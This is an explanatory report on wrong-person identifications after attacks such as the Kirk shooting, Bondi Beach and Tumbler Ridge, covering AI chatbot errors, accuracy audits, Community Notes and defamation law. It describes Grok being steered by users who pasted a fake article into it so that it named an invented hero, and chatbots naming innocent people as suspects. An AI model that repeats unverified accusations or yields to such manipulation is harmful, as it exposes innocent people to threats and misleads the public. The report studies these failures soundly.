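### Real names in the wrong role

Software can also get the answer wrong by incorrectly combining details from accurate pages. This may have happened on the evening of 11 September 2025, when Google's AI Overview identified the last man to ask Kirk a question as the FBI's person of interest. He had been talking to Kirk shortly before the shot, so many articles presumably mentioned both him and the person of interest.

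Google told CBS News that its systems might have "misinterpreted web content or missed some context" and that the vast majority of searches on the topic gave accurate answers. The false statement had disappeared by the next morning. Microsoft's Copilot made a similar mistake when it named the court reporter Martin Bernklau as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered.

An AI answer can link to a page that does not support it. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about 1 in 9 factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Only a small fraction of the unsupported claims were fabricated, while the rest lacked citations. Google said the summaries sometimes combine several pages.

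Software can also misread jokes. After a gunman shot at Donald Trump at a rally in July 2024, Grok wrote headlines for X based on users' posts. One headline wrongly reported that Vice President Kamala Harris had been shot. The error seems to have come from some users' jokes about President Biden having earlier confused her name with Trump's. Another headline was a question about whether an actor from *Home Alone 2*, a film in which Trump briefly appears, had been shot at the rally.

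The Wall Street Journal's *Elon Musk Wants His AI Bot to Deliver the News* (2024) reports that Grok also named the wrong man as the gunman and called him a member of antifa, a loose network of people on the far left. The summaries carried a note that Grok can make mistakes and that readers should verify its output. To verify the gunman's name, readers would have had to wait for the authorities, who later gave a different one. X did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

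The month before, Musk had told advertisers that X was using AI "to sum up the aggregated input from millions of users". A summary may accurately reflect what users are saying even when most of them are guessing. It becomes a wrong-person identification when the headline leaves out "users are saying" and presents a wrong guess as news.

Two days after the shooting, the Journal asked ChatGPT about it. ChatGPT summarised the attack and included a warning that it was "not a real-time news product". The warning was sensible, but ChatGPT had two days of news reports to draw on, so the comparison makes it look better than it should.

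Like Grok, Google's Gemini has treated comedy as fact. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union ran with the BBC, found that when asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented lines from a satirical Radio France programme as factual reporting.

### An invented hero at Bondi Beach

Ahmed al Ahmed, a Sydney shopkeeper, tackled one of the Bondi Beach gunmen in December 2025 and took his gun. He was in hospital with gunshot wounds when Grok began crediting an invented "Edward Crabtree" with disarming the gunman. Startup Daily's *How AI played a central role in spreading misinformation* (2025) gives the times of most of these events.

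- At about 6:40 pm on Sunday 14 December, the attack began.
- By 9:46 pm, someone had posted an article on X from a website called The Daily, which claimed to have interviewed Crabtree in hospital.
- At 12:20 am, Nathan Ruser, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, warned on X that the story was AI-generated disinformation.
- At 12:25 am, Grok first named Crabtree as the hero.
- Over the next few hours, Grok gave some users Crabtree's name, offered others a choice of two names, and told others that the story was fake.
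- At 4 am, it was still telling some users that Crabtree was the hero.

The article and the site that published it contained several clues that the story was false. Atkinson (2025), in *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity*, found that the site's other headlines all led to one page about carbon emissions. The article also wrongly put the attack on Saturday afternoon. Grok's reply gave the correct date, so anyone who read only the reply would have missed that clue. The reply repeated the article's claim that the hero had pinned the gunman down until police arrived, although the video shows the gunman walking away.

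Grok apparently gave the right name at first. According to Information Age, one user demanded the hero's "real name" and Grok replied that it was Ahmed. A second user then pasted in the fake article, and Grok switched to Crabtree. Other accounts tried the same thing with mixed success. This was partly deliberate manipulation, but Grok also gave the false name to people who had not asked for it, including a user who was asking about a children's book.

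Asking about the false name made the error more likely. One user posted that the hero was Crabtree, then replied to the post asking Grok who Edward Crabtree was. The only pages about a heroic Edward Crabtree were the fake article and posts based on it, so searching for his name would mostly return the hoax. Asking "who disarmed the gunman?" was more likely to return reports about Ahmed.

Readers had little to check, because Grok's replies did not link to their sources and rarely named them. Startup Daily doubted that the replies had spread very far, since most people seemed to be asking Grok to support something they already believed. The hoax also spread without Grok, and had already moved from X to other sites by the time Grok first replied.

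Grok made different errors with pictures of Ahmed. It described the genuine video of him tackling the gunman as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree. It also identified a photograph of him as an Israeli hostage held by Hamas, citing CNN, according to Asianet Newsable's *Bondi Beach shooting* (2025), a reprint of an AFP report. A fake article could not explain these answers. The video may have been too new for any page to describe it, and Grok may have produced an unrelated description instead of a message that it had found no match. xAI has not explained the errors and sent only its automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies," when The Sydney Morning Herald sought comment for *Fake hero, wrong suspect* (2025).

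Mistakes about victims and rescuers can harm people much as mistakes about suspects do. Online users claimed that a wounded survivor of the attack had faked his injuries, and as evidence they shared a Grok reply that called a genuine photograph of him "staged" or "fake".

### The man mistaken for a Bondi gunman

AI does not seem to have caused the best-known misidentification after the same attack, in which a Sydney man named Naveed Akram was mistaken for one of the gunmen, who has the same name. People searched Facebook for the gunman and found the other man's page, according to EBU Spotlight's *The Bondi Beach terror attack*. DW traced the photograph they shared, which shows him in a green cricket shirt, to a Facebook post from November 2019.

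His LinkedIn page was also public, so people could post his work history. Australian Financial Review's *The 5 fake Bondi attack stories spread by AI and social media* (2025) reports that accounts based in India then promoted the claim heavily. Despite the headline, the article's account of this case mentions no AI tool, and anyone could have made the mistake in seconds by searching for the gunman's name.

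AI may have contributed more to other false claims about the gunmen, such as the "David Cohen" profile. Wise and colleagues also found that people had used the doctored pictures of the magazine writer after an earlier shooting, in August 2025. People can invent a suspect with AI or reuse an old fake without asking a chatbot who did it.

The Australian Financial Review also reports that CBS News picked up the claim about the namesake. A chatbot that relied only on established outlets could therefore have repeated it, although there is no evidence that one did.

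### Answers when nobody knows

A chatbot could avoid many of these errors by replying that police have not named anyone. NewsGuard's audits suggest that during 2024 and 2025 chatbots became much less likely to decline to answer, just as they gained web search.

Each audit covers ten false claims. Researchers put each claim to the chatbots as a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious request meant to bypass safeguards (Euronews, 2025). For a manhunt, these might be "Did this man shoot Kirk?", "Why did this man shoot Kirk?" and "Write a news report about how this man shot Kirk."

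NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that the ten leading chatbots, when tested on false claims, repeated them 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% of the time a year later. Over the same period, the share of questions they left unanswered fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard blames live web search, which exposed the chatbots to unreliable pages that they treated as credible.

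NewsGuard classifies every response as a repeated falsehood, a non-response or a correction, so the same figures imply that corrections also rose, from 51% to 65%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that answering more questions and searching the web made chatbots more accurate on some prompts, while they amplified misinformation on others.

About half of the increase in false answers could be because chatbots stopped declining to answer. In 2024 they answered 69% of questions and gave false answers to 18% of all questions, so 26% of their answers were false. If they had answered every question at that error rate, the share of questions answered falsely would have risen from 18% to 26%. The further rise to 35% means that the answers themselves got worse, that the questions chatbots used to decline were harder, or that the later set of claims was more difficult.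 The audits can't separate these explanations.

The EBU study found a similar fall in refusals among four assistants. They declined 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%) in 2025, compared with 3% in an earlier round by the BBC.

NewsGuard's "fail rate" counts non-responses as well as repeated falsehoods, which is reasonable when a correction is available. But in the first hours of a manhunt, "I can't confirm who did this" may be the best possible answer, and counting it as a failure would reward a chatbot for guessing. When more is known, a reply such as "police have named nobody, and this claim comes from a fake Fox account" would be better and would probably count as a correction.

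### General news tests and identification

The ten Grok posts that CBS News reported are direct evidence that Grok misidentified people, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate because CBS did not say how many times people asked Grok about the killer, or how often it replied that police had not named anyone.

The larger tests have better-defined sets of questions but mostly measure general news accuracy. They include NewsGuard's audits, the EBU study, a trial by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, an experiment by NPR with NewsGuard, and a Forum AI study described in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The latest overall rate in NewsGuard's public audit summaries is for January 2026, from its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots again in May but supplies that report only to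 people who fill in a form.

| Test | Questions | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EBU and BBC, May and June 2025 | 30 common news questions to four assistants, in 14 languages | 45% of answers had a significant problem, and 20% had a significant accuracy problem |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Ten false claims, put to 11 chatbots | More than 28% of answers repeated the falsehood |
| Full Fact, from February 2026 | Neutral questions about claims its reporters were checking | 39 major errors in the first five months |
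| Forum AI, published May 2026 | More than 3,100 news questions to four chatbots | Nearly 36% of answers about elections had a factual error |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 30 questions about state propaganda, to six chatbots | Chatbots corrected the falsehood about three-quarters of the time |

Some of the questions behind these percentages involved violent attacks. NewsGuard's June 2025 audit, for example, included a claim about the shooting of two Minnesota lawmakers. But the percentages also cover questions about wars, budgets and elections, so they don't measure how likely a chatbot is to name an innocent person.

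The EBU study shows that chatbots have trouble with fast-changing facts. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers to a common set of questions. Forty-seven percent of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The suspect in a case can change even faster than a death toll, since police may detain one person, release them and name somebody else within two days.

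The researchers had asked the assistants to use each broadcaster's own reporting where possible, which an ordinary user seldom does. Much of the 45% also came from missing or misleading sources, which an answer can have even when it names the right person. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, and each of the other assistants had them in under 25%.

NewsGuard's results depend heavily on which ten claims it picks. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports that the chatbots repeated falsehoods 28% of the time in June 2025 and 20% in July. The rate then rose to 35% in August. A single claim that every chatbot repeated in all three wordings would add ten percentage points, so the drop from August 2025 to January 2026 isn't good evidence that chatbots improved.

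Someone asking a sincere, neutral question should also get better answers than the overall rate suggests, because two of the three wordings push the chatbot towards the false claim. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends using these wordings on the grounds that some people use chatbots to confirm what they already think or to produce propaganda. Such questions do come up after an attack, as when people asked Grok about Edward Crabtree.

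### Before and after a fact check

Full Fact's trial comes closer to breaking-news conditions because its reporters questioned the chatbots just before publishing a fact check, when reliable information was scarcer. They tested ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three versions of Gemini, and asked again after publication.

Most of the errors Full Fact lists involve pictures, videos and political claims. Several models labelled an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real, and Grok misidentified a clip of a fire in Glasgow as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. One Gemini model correctly rejected a false story about Prince William, but then made a false claim about King Charles and linked to fake news articles as evidence, and Grok has also used a fabricated page as a source.

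Publishing the fact checks often helped. Afterwards, every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture or had mistaken a Green Party campaign video for a victory celebration gave a correct answer. But two Gemini models kept identifying an AI-generated picture of Earth as an image from the Artemis II space mission. Grok stopped attributing a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then generated a false claim that he was not the mayor.

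We can't turn 39 errors into an error rate, because Full Fact does not give the total number of answers. OpenAI objected that the trial used a channel for software developers instead of the ordinary ChatGPT, and gave the model links to social media posts instead of the pictures themselves. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, although Full Fact said one of the three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was from Google's most recent generation. X did not respond.

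Google added that when it tried the same claims on the Gemini website, Gemini consistently debunked them. That suggests the public version can give correct answers, but Google ran its check after Full Fact had contacted it, when Gemini could have been drawing on the published fact checks. The retest doesn't show how the website would have answered earlier, when a person in a manhunt most needs the answer to be right.

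### Do newer models decline more often?

The 2026 tests don't provide good evidence that newer models are more likely to say that nobody knows the answer. Full Fact counted errors, and NewsGuard's published figure for January covers repeated falsehoods. NPR sorted answers into debunked, muddled and failed, with no separate category for declining to answer.

The NPR results are still the most encouraging sign of improvement. The researchers asked the chatbots a neutral question and a leading one about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. All six chatbots, including Grok, pointed out the false premise. Seven months earlier, users asking about Edward Crabtree often did not get this kind of correction.

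The chatbots also failed less often than ordinary search engines. NPR counted a search engine as failing when the only relevant links on its first page repeated the falsehood. Someone who searches for a suspect's name instead of asking a chatbot may therefore find the same rumours without any correction.

The short AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots. Google's summaries corrected the falsehood most of the time, while Microsoft Bing's usually did not. Google disagreed with the method and said many answers that NPR counted as failures gave useful context and links. It also called the questions rare and unrepresentative of normal use. That objection is weaker in a manhunt, where a wrong answer to even a rare question about a private person can do serious harm.

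State propaganda was probably an easier test than an unsolved shooting, because NewsGuard had already fact-checked every story and some were months old. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. That is usually the case in the first hours after an attack.

A chatbot's answer can also mention uncertainty too late to be much use. In an answer to NPR's researchers, Meta AI attributed a claim about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine Le Point, but the claim came from a video impersonating the magazine. The caveat that Meta AI had found no official confirmation appeared only in the sixth paragraph and again at the end. If the first paragraph had named a murder suspect, many readers would have stopped before reaching the caveat.

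After NPR shared the questions that Bing had got wrong, Microsoft stopped Bing from producing AI summaries for them. This works only after someone has reported an error, and in a manhunt the first report may come from the person just accused in the summary.

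## What stops a wrong name from spreading, and can AI help?

Wrongly accused people seldom convince strangers with their own denials, so they need someone more credible to contradict the rumour. Police are well placed to do this once they know who the culprit is, but they took three days to do so after the shootings in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

### The clearing in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people at a school and a nearby home and died at the scene. Within hours an X account called The Pleb Reporter posted photographs of a 25-year-old woman in another province, Ontario, and identified her as the killer, according to The Tyee (2026). Some early news reports had given the killer the woman's surname, which Van Rootselaar's mother had also used. The only other link the woman's mother could think of was that her daughter, like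 the killer, is transgender.

The account apologised at 1:06 the next morning and said it was asking others to take the picture down. Tumbler Ridgelines' *Social Media Lays Blame—Twice—on the Wrong Person* (2026) reports that police named Van Rootselaar that Wednesday, and that the woman's mother told AFP her daughter was alive, "devastated" and afraid to go outside. On Friday, Dwayne McDonald, a deputy commissioner of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), addressed the woman by her first name at a news conference. "This did not need to happen," he said. "We know you are not involved."

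Police could probably have said this on Wednesday. The killer was dead and they had published the killer's name, so clearing someone else would not have tipped off a fugitive. They were busy, and the RCMP's *Investigative update on Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) describes two crime scenes and interviews with more than 80 people. But clearing the person took only a few sentences of that update.

Publicly clearing someone also brings the accusation to people who had never heard it. McDonald gave only a first name and a province, but news reports then printed the woman's full name. Whether an announcement does more good than harm depends mostly on how far the rumour has already spread. If 500,000 people believe it, and the announcement reaches 60% of them and convinces 90% of those, there are 270,000 fewer believers. If it also reaches 2 million new people and makes 1% of them suspicious, that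 adds 20,000, so the accused person is still much better off. If only 5,000 people had believed the rumour, the same announcement would have made things worse, and police would do better to contact the people posting it. In Tumbler Ridge the rumour had spread across several platforms, so speaking publicly was the right choice.

Police also published a confirmed photograph of the killer to quell the false accusations, according to CP24 (2026). This may have been the more useful step, because one correct picture contradicts every wrong one without repeating an innocent person's name. Users had also spread a photograph of a man in a pink tank top holding a gun and called him the killer. The man, a self-described far-right commentator, denied it in an Instagram Story, which disappears after 24 hours. The police update cleared the Ontario woman but didn't mention him. If police clear only some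 people by name, others may read their silence about the rest as suspicion, and a confirmed picture avoids this problem.

Officials in Rhode Island had no such picture when users accused a Brown University student in December 2025. According to ABC6's *‘Just knock it off’*, the attorney general called rumours about a political, religious or racial motive unfounded. He could tell that the rumours lacked evidence, but he couldn't offer another explanation because the gunman was still unidentified, and the accusations continued.

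### Rules for platforms and newsrooms

Reddit had banned users from posting personal information years before the Boston bombing, partly to prevent witch hunts. Its general manager acknowledged in his 2013 apology that the ban had not prevented the one that followed the bombing. Such a rule covers addresses and phone numbers, but someone can accuse an innocent person with only a name and a public profile picture. Stopping false accusations therefore depends largely on the volunteers who moderate each forum. Moderators of the Providence forum kept most accusations out during the Brown search. X, however, told the paralegal falsely accused of killing Charlie Kirk that the posts about her broke no rules.

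A platform could go further and remove any name that police have not confirmed. That would have protected Sunil Tripathi and the woman in Ontario. But it would also have removed the correct name of the immigration agent who shot Renee Good, which reporters found through court records. If the platform also accepted a checkable document as confirmation, that kind of reporting could stay up, but moderators would have to judge the documents, and there might be thousands of posts to review.

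Newsrooms can apply such a rule more easily because they publish fewer names. In Tumbler Ridge, waiting for the police would have taken about a day. Some outlets published the wrong surname, and Global News reports that journalists from some organisations shared the woman's picture. Outlets later apologised. A confirmation rule has to cover reporters' personal accounts as well as articles, since journalists spread Tripathi's name mostly by reposting it. Requiring two sources isn't enough if both got the name from the same post.

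### Asking a chatbot to check

Since March 2025, X users have been able to tag Grok under a post and ask whether it is true. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand counted more than 1.5 million English-language fact-checking requests that X users made to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September that year. They also compared the bots with professional fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the professionals 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the professionals agreed with each other 64.0% of the time.

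*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), a later version of the study with 188 posts, found a narrower gap. Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. So Grok matched a professional's verdict about as often as another professional did. But the professionals disagreed on about four posts in ten, which suggests that many posts had no clear answer, and none of these figures measures how often Grok is right about a named suspect.

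Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Half of Grok's replies came within 59 seconds. Of the posts it was asked about and answered, it rated 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and declined to judge only 2.1%. That is low for a tool people consult during a manhunt, when often nobody knows the answer. But only about 5% of the posts concerned crime, law or safety, so Grok may decline more often after an attack.

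The replies were also hard to check. About 30% named a source or gave a link, while about 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches. Someone who reads that "reports say" a man is the killer can't tell whether Grok found a police statement or the rumour itself.

Grok has been wrong about images from several violent events. In the first days of the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, it made errors about an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport that drew over 6.8 million views, according to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025). Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train attack* reports that Grok and the AI summaries in Google Lens treated fake footage as genuine after a stabbing on a British train. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) found a more mixed record in this year's Middle East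 conflict, where Grok sometimes missed manipulated pictures but also gave accurate answers that cited professional fact-checkers.

Few people see Grok's replies, even when they are correct. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025 and found that the median reply had 44 views. Users who wanted to verify a post typically asked about six hours after it appeared. A correct reply may stop the person who asked from sharing a wrong name, but it does little about a post that a million people have already seen.

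People who do see such replies seem to take them seriously. In an experiment by Renault, Mosleh and Rand with 1,592 Americans, AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional ones do. Reactions split along party lines when participants knew a fact-check came from Grok, but not when it came from Perplexity. This persuasiveness is dangerous if the chatbot is wrong, because an innocent person then has to rebut a fact-check as well as a rumour.

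### Notes under posts

X's Community Notes reach more people than a chatbot's reply because they appear under the post. Volunteers propose a note and others rate it. The note goes public only if people who usually disagree find it helpful, which in practice takes at least ten ratings. This makes it hard for one political side to push through a note accusing somebody, but the process takes time.

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that one study found 97% of a sample of published notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be entirely accurate. Notes about an unidentified gunman could be less accurate, because the volunteers writing them may have only a police press conference to cite, while those writing about vaccines can cite years of research.

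Speed is the bigger problem. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of research on the programme, puts the average wait for a published note at 15 hours, by which time a post has typically reached 80% of its audience. Bobek and colleagues found a median of 21 hours for posts that people had asked Grok about. In Wack and Warren's newer sample, the median note appeared 7.3 hours after somebody first questioned the post. Notes may have become faster, but Wack and Warren measured from the first question instead of from the post, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Only 3.3% of the questioned posts had a published note.

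Another study that Miller and colleagues cite found that reposts fall by 46% once a note appears. If views fall by the same proportion, a note that appears after 80% of the audience has seen the post prevents about 9% of total views (46% of the remaining 20%), while one that appears after 20% have seen it prevents about 37%. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) found signs that very late notes can backfire by drawing attention to old posts.

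Someone has usually replied to a misleading post on X with a correction long before a Community Note appears. In *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025), over 99% of the misleading posts that later got a note had already received a reply disputing them. But replies, like the tweet pointing out that Tripathi was too tall, are less prominent than notes.

AI now writes many of the Community Notes on X, although volunteers still decide which notes appear. X opened the programme to AI writers in September 2025. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes for X's owner, report that their AI writer produced 52% of the notes published in June 2026. On posts where somebody else also proposed a note, the AI's surviving note came first 60% of the time.

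This system can't react to a wrong name immediately because it waits for users to show that they doubt a post. Its fastest feed includes some posts within nine minutes, but the median post is about three hours old when it reaches the feed. The AI then has to find sources, and volunteers have to rate what it writes. One of its checks would be useful in a manhunt. A note that says a picture comes from somewhere else must cite a source showing exactly the same picture, so the AI couldn't dismiss a photograph just because it looked like an old one.

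The results on AI's speed were less favourable in an independent field test, Li and Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), in which an AI proposed 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026. Raters liked them better than human notes on the same posts, with moderate raters about ten percentage points more favourable. Yet only 13% of the AI's notes went public, compared with 18% of the human ones, probably because the AI got the posts later and its notes collected fewer ratings. The AI did best on subjects such as health, where authoritative sources already exist, and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. Miller and colleagues likewise write that human notes often do well on rapidly evolving topics.

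Chatbots may also have drawn people away from writing notes. Indicator, a news site that covers online deception, describes a working paper in which requests, notes and ratings all fell below their expected trend in the three months after Grok's launch on X. AI writers have since more than replaced any lost notes, as the number published each day rose by 86% in the year to September 2026. But there is less independent checking when fewer people write notes and more people ask Grok. In late 2025 Grok told users that "multiple fact-checks" had dated a genuine new video to 2017. It was relying on one proposed note that nobody had verified, according to That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”*.

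X's rules also prevent notes from confirming that a post is accurate. Volunteers can write such notes, but the software never publishes them. When police have arrested the right person and users doubt it, volunteers can therefore use notes to correct posts that show the wrong man, but not to support posts that show the right one.

### Labels on AI-made faces

Labels could have helped in Minneapolis, where people shared faces that Grok had invented for a masked agent. An "AI-generated" label would have given viewers a reason not to search for anyone who looked like the picture, but it would not have shown that the name attached to the picture was wrong.

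Existing notes deal with AI-made content slowly but fairly well. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) found that the first note on an AI-generated video on X took a median of 11.3 hours to appear, compared with 9.1 hours for other videos. Once volunteers had written a note, they agreed on 36% of the AI-generated videos and about 30% of the others. Perhaps volunteers agree more easily about a visible flaw, such as a merged hand, than about a political claim.

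Automatic detection would be faster, but it also makes mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pictures circulating after an attack are AI-made, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the genuine ones. It would flag 45 fakes and about 48 real photographs. If one of those real photographs is the picture police released, people may ignore the best evidence they have. A chatbot that labels the pictures it makes avoids flagging real ones, but people can crop the label out.

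Most of the innocent people in these cases appeared in genuine photographs. A perfect detector of fake images would have classified the pictures of Tripathi, Michael Mallinson and the woman in Ontario as real. Putting warning labels on fake images might even have made those pictures more convincing. Wack and Warren cite an experiment in which warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines that had no warning.

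### Comparing two photographs

Face recognition can also test an existing accusation. The user compares one photograph of the accused with one of the suspect, so the false match rate f applies once instead of once for every stranger in a gallery. If f is 1 in 100,000, a match seems almost conclusive.

That rate describes people who were not picked for their looks. Crowds often accuse someone because they resemble the suspect, and software is far more likely to confuse two people who look alike. The relevant figure is the false match rate among people chosen in the same way, f′. If h is the chance that the software matches two photographs of the same person, a match changes the odds of guilt like this:

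odds after a match = odds before × h / f′

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the accused person is the suspect, and h is 90%. The values of f′ below are invented, but they show how much the result depends on how the crowd found the person.

| How the crowd found the person | f′ | Chance that a matched person is the suspect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Through a shared name | 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% |
| By noticing a likeness | 1 in 100 | 48% |
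| By choosing the closest of many likenesses | 1 in 10 | 8% |

If the person was the top result of a face search, running the same software on the same two pictures adds no evidence. It will return the same score that led to the accusation, so the chance stays at 1%.

The comparison is therefore most useful against namesake errors. The two Sydney men called Naveed Akram were confused because they shared a name, and the mistake didn't depend on any resemblance. Given a verified picture of the gunman, software would very likely have told them apart, as would most people if they had looked at both pictures before posting.

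A non-match can help an innocent person, but only if the suspect's picture is good. If someone has a 50% chance of being the suspect and the software misses 1% of true matches, a non-match lowers that chance to about 1%. If a blurred still makes the software miss 60%, the chance only falls to about 38%. Someone who treated that result as proof of innocence could persuade others to stop looking at the right man. PolitiFact found people making a similar mistake when judging Tyler Robinson's mugshot by eye.

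A comparison is also only useful if the suspect's picture shows the suspect, and the man users compared with Mallinson was not the gunman. An innocent lookalike who agreed to a comparison would risk a false match, and strangers could then quote the match score as evidence.

### What exists in the first hours

Most of these checks depend on facts that somebody has already established. Fact-checkers need evidence, note writers need sources, and comparing photographs requires a confirmed picture of the suspect. AI can pass this material on faster, but it can do little to help until the material exists.

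Researchers from Stanford and other institutions gave 15 AI models more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had already rated. They found that chatbots struggled to fact-check the claims, but that curated evidence could help (Stanford Cyber Policy Center, *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*). Such evidence takes time to gather and may not be enough, since some of the errors in Full Fact's trial persisted after the charity had published its fact checks.

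The Ontario woman wrongly named as the Tumbler Ridge killer could be ruled out because she was alive and the killer was dead. AFP learned she was alive from a message her mother wrote the day after the shooting, two days before police cleared the daughter. A chatbot searching the web on the first evening could have found the accusation but not the message, because her mother hadn't written it yet.

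## Who is legally responsible for a wrong name?

Corrections and official statements clearing a wrongly named person can limit the damage, but the person usually has to sue for defamation to get compensation. Their chances depend heavily on whether the defendant is an individual, a newspaper, a site that hosts other people's posts or a company whose chatbot wrote the accusation.

Defamation is a false statement of fact, made to others about an identifiable person, that harms that person. The statement doesn't have to name them. The two runners who sued the New York Post over its "Bag Men" front page were recognisable from their photograph.

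In the United States, the speaker must also have been at fault. A private person such as Michael Mallinson generally has to show only that the speaker was careless. A public figure must prove "actual malice". *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a Delaware court opinion, explains that this means the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The term does not refer to spite. So someone who sincerely but carelessly calls a stranger a murderer may be liable if the stranger is a private person, but not if the stranger is a public figure such as a senator.

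States differ on what harm a plaintiff must prove. Delaware doesn't require proof of financial loss for certain kinds of accusation. Tennessee requires evidence of harm, but emotional distress can be enough. This matters for people wrongly named in a manhunt, who often suffer more from threats than from lost income.

### A professor and a tarot reader

In November 2022, four University of Idaho students were stabbed to death in Moscow, Idaho. About two weeks later, Ashley Guillard, a Texas woman who believes she is psychic, began claiming on TikTok that Rebecca Scofield, a history professor, had ordered a killing to hide an affair with one of the victims. According to the court's order in *Scofield v. Guillard*, Scofield alleged that she had never met any of the students and that Guillard had posted more than 100 videos about her.

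Guillard got the idea from tarot cards. She posted Scofield's photograph and contact details and kept making accusations until August 2025, a month after Bryan Kohberger pleaded guilty to the murders.

The court decided part of the case in Scofield's favour without a trial, leaving a jury to set the damages. In February 2026 the jurors took less than two hours to award her $10 million, ten times what her lawyers had requested, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Tarot TikToker must pay $10M to professor she accused in Moscow murders*. The award included $7.5 million to punish Guillard and deter others.

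An accusation based on a tarot reading can be defamatory. The Popehat Report's *Can A Tarot Card Reading Be Defamatory, Part II* discusses whether an accusation that openly rests on magic is pure opinion, which the First Amendment protects. But Guillard went beyond describing her cards. She made a factual claim, that Scofield had ordered a murder, and Scofield won. Someone who writes "Grok says he's the killer" probably can't avoid liability by naming the source either. Fuller (2026), in *Defamation by AI*, warns that claims against people who repeat a chatbot's inventions could surge.

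Scofield's case was unusually strong because one woman had posted under her own name for almost three years and the real killer had confessed. Most people in a crowdsourced manhunt post only once or twice. An individual may also be unable to pay a $10 million award.

### What newspapers can and can't report

A newspaper is easier to find than a TikTok user and more likely to have money. It can also be liable without accusing anyone of a crime. In August 2026, a federal jury in Alabama awarded Kai Spears, a former college basketball player, $9.25 million against the New York Times (Dickerson, 2026, *W.Va. natives help secure $9.25M verdict against NY Times*). The newspaper had wrongly put him at the scene of a deadly shooting (LaChance, 2026, *Former U. Alabama Athlete Wins $9.25 Million Against NY Times*). Being near a shooting isn't an offence, but readers may wonder why someone was there.

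In most US states, reporters have a legal defence if they fairly and accurately report an official statement or court document that turns out to be wrong. An outlet that accurately reports that police have called a man a person of interest is therefore much safer than one that calls him the killer. The defence wouldn't have helped the journalists who wrote that police had named Sunil Tripathi over the radio, because nobody has found a recording in which they did.

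US law gives lawyers even broader protection for what they put in court papers. The family whose address ended up in the Cornell court file by mistake would probably have trouble suing the lawyers for defamation.

### Why platforms are rarely liable for posts

Mallinson probably couldn't win a defamation case against X in an American court over the thousands of posts about him on the platform. Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act shields companies from liability over comments, ads, pictures and videos on their platforms (Bloomberg Law, *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge*, 2026). Under this law, courts can't treat an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided.

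Congress passed Section 230 partly in response to a 1995 case against Prodigy, an early online service. A New York court treated Prodigy as the publisher of a user's post because the company moderated its message boards. Under that ruling, a company that deleted some harmful posts risked liability for any it missed, and could avoid the risk by deleting nothing. Section 230 removed this incentive not to moderate.

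Platforms' immunity also protects accurate posts. If X were liable for every accusation, it would have good reason to delete any name as soon as somebody complained, including the correct name of the agent who shot Renee Good. But immunity also means a platform can leave a false accusation up even after the victim has reported it, as X did when users accused a paralegal of killing Charlie Kirk.

Search engines get similar protection. In *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, Goldman quotes a 2025 federal ruling that the law generally protects them from liability for how they moderate content that others created. Google is therefore unlikely to be liable for listing links to false accusations.

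Section 230 protects users as well as companies. In 2006 California's Supreme Court applied it to a woman who had posted somebody else's article online. A person who only reposts an accusation may therefore be protected even if the original author isn't. The protection doesn't cover anything they add themselves, such as "this is definitely him". Much of the spread of a wrong name comes from plain reposts, so most of the people who spread it may not be liable.

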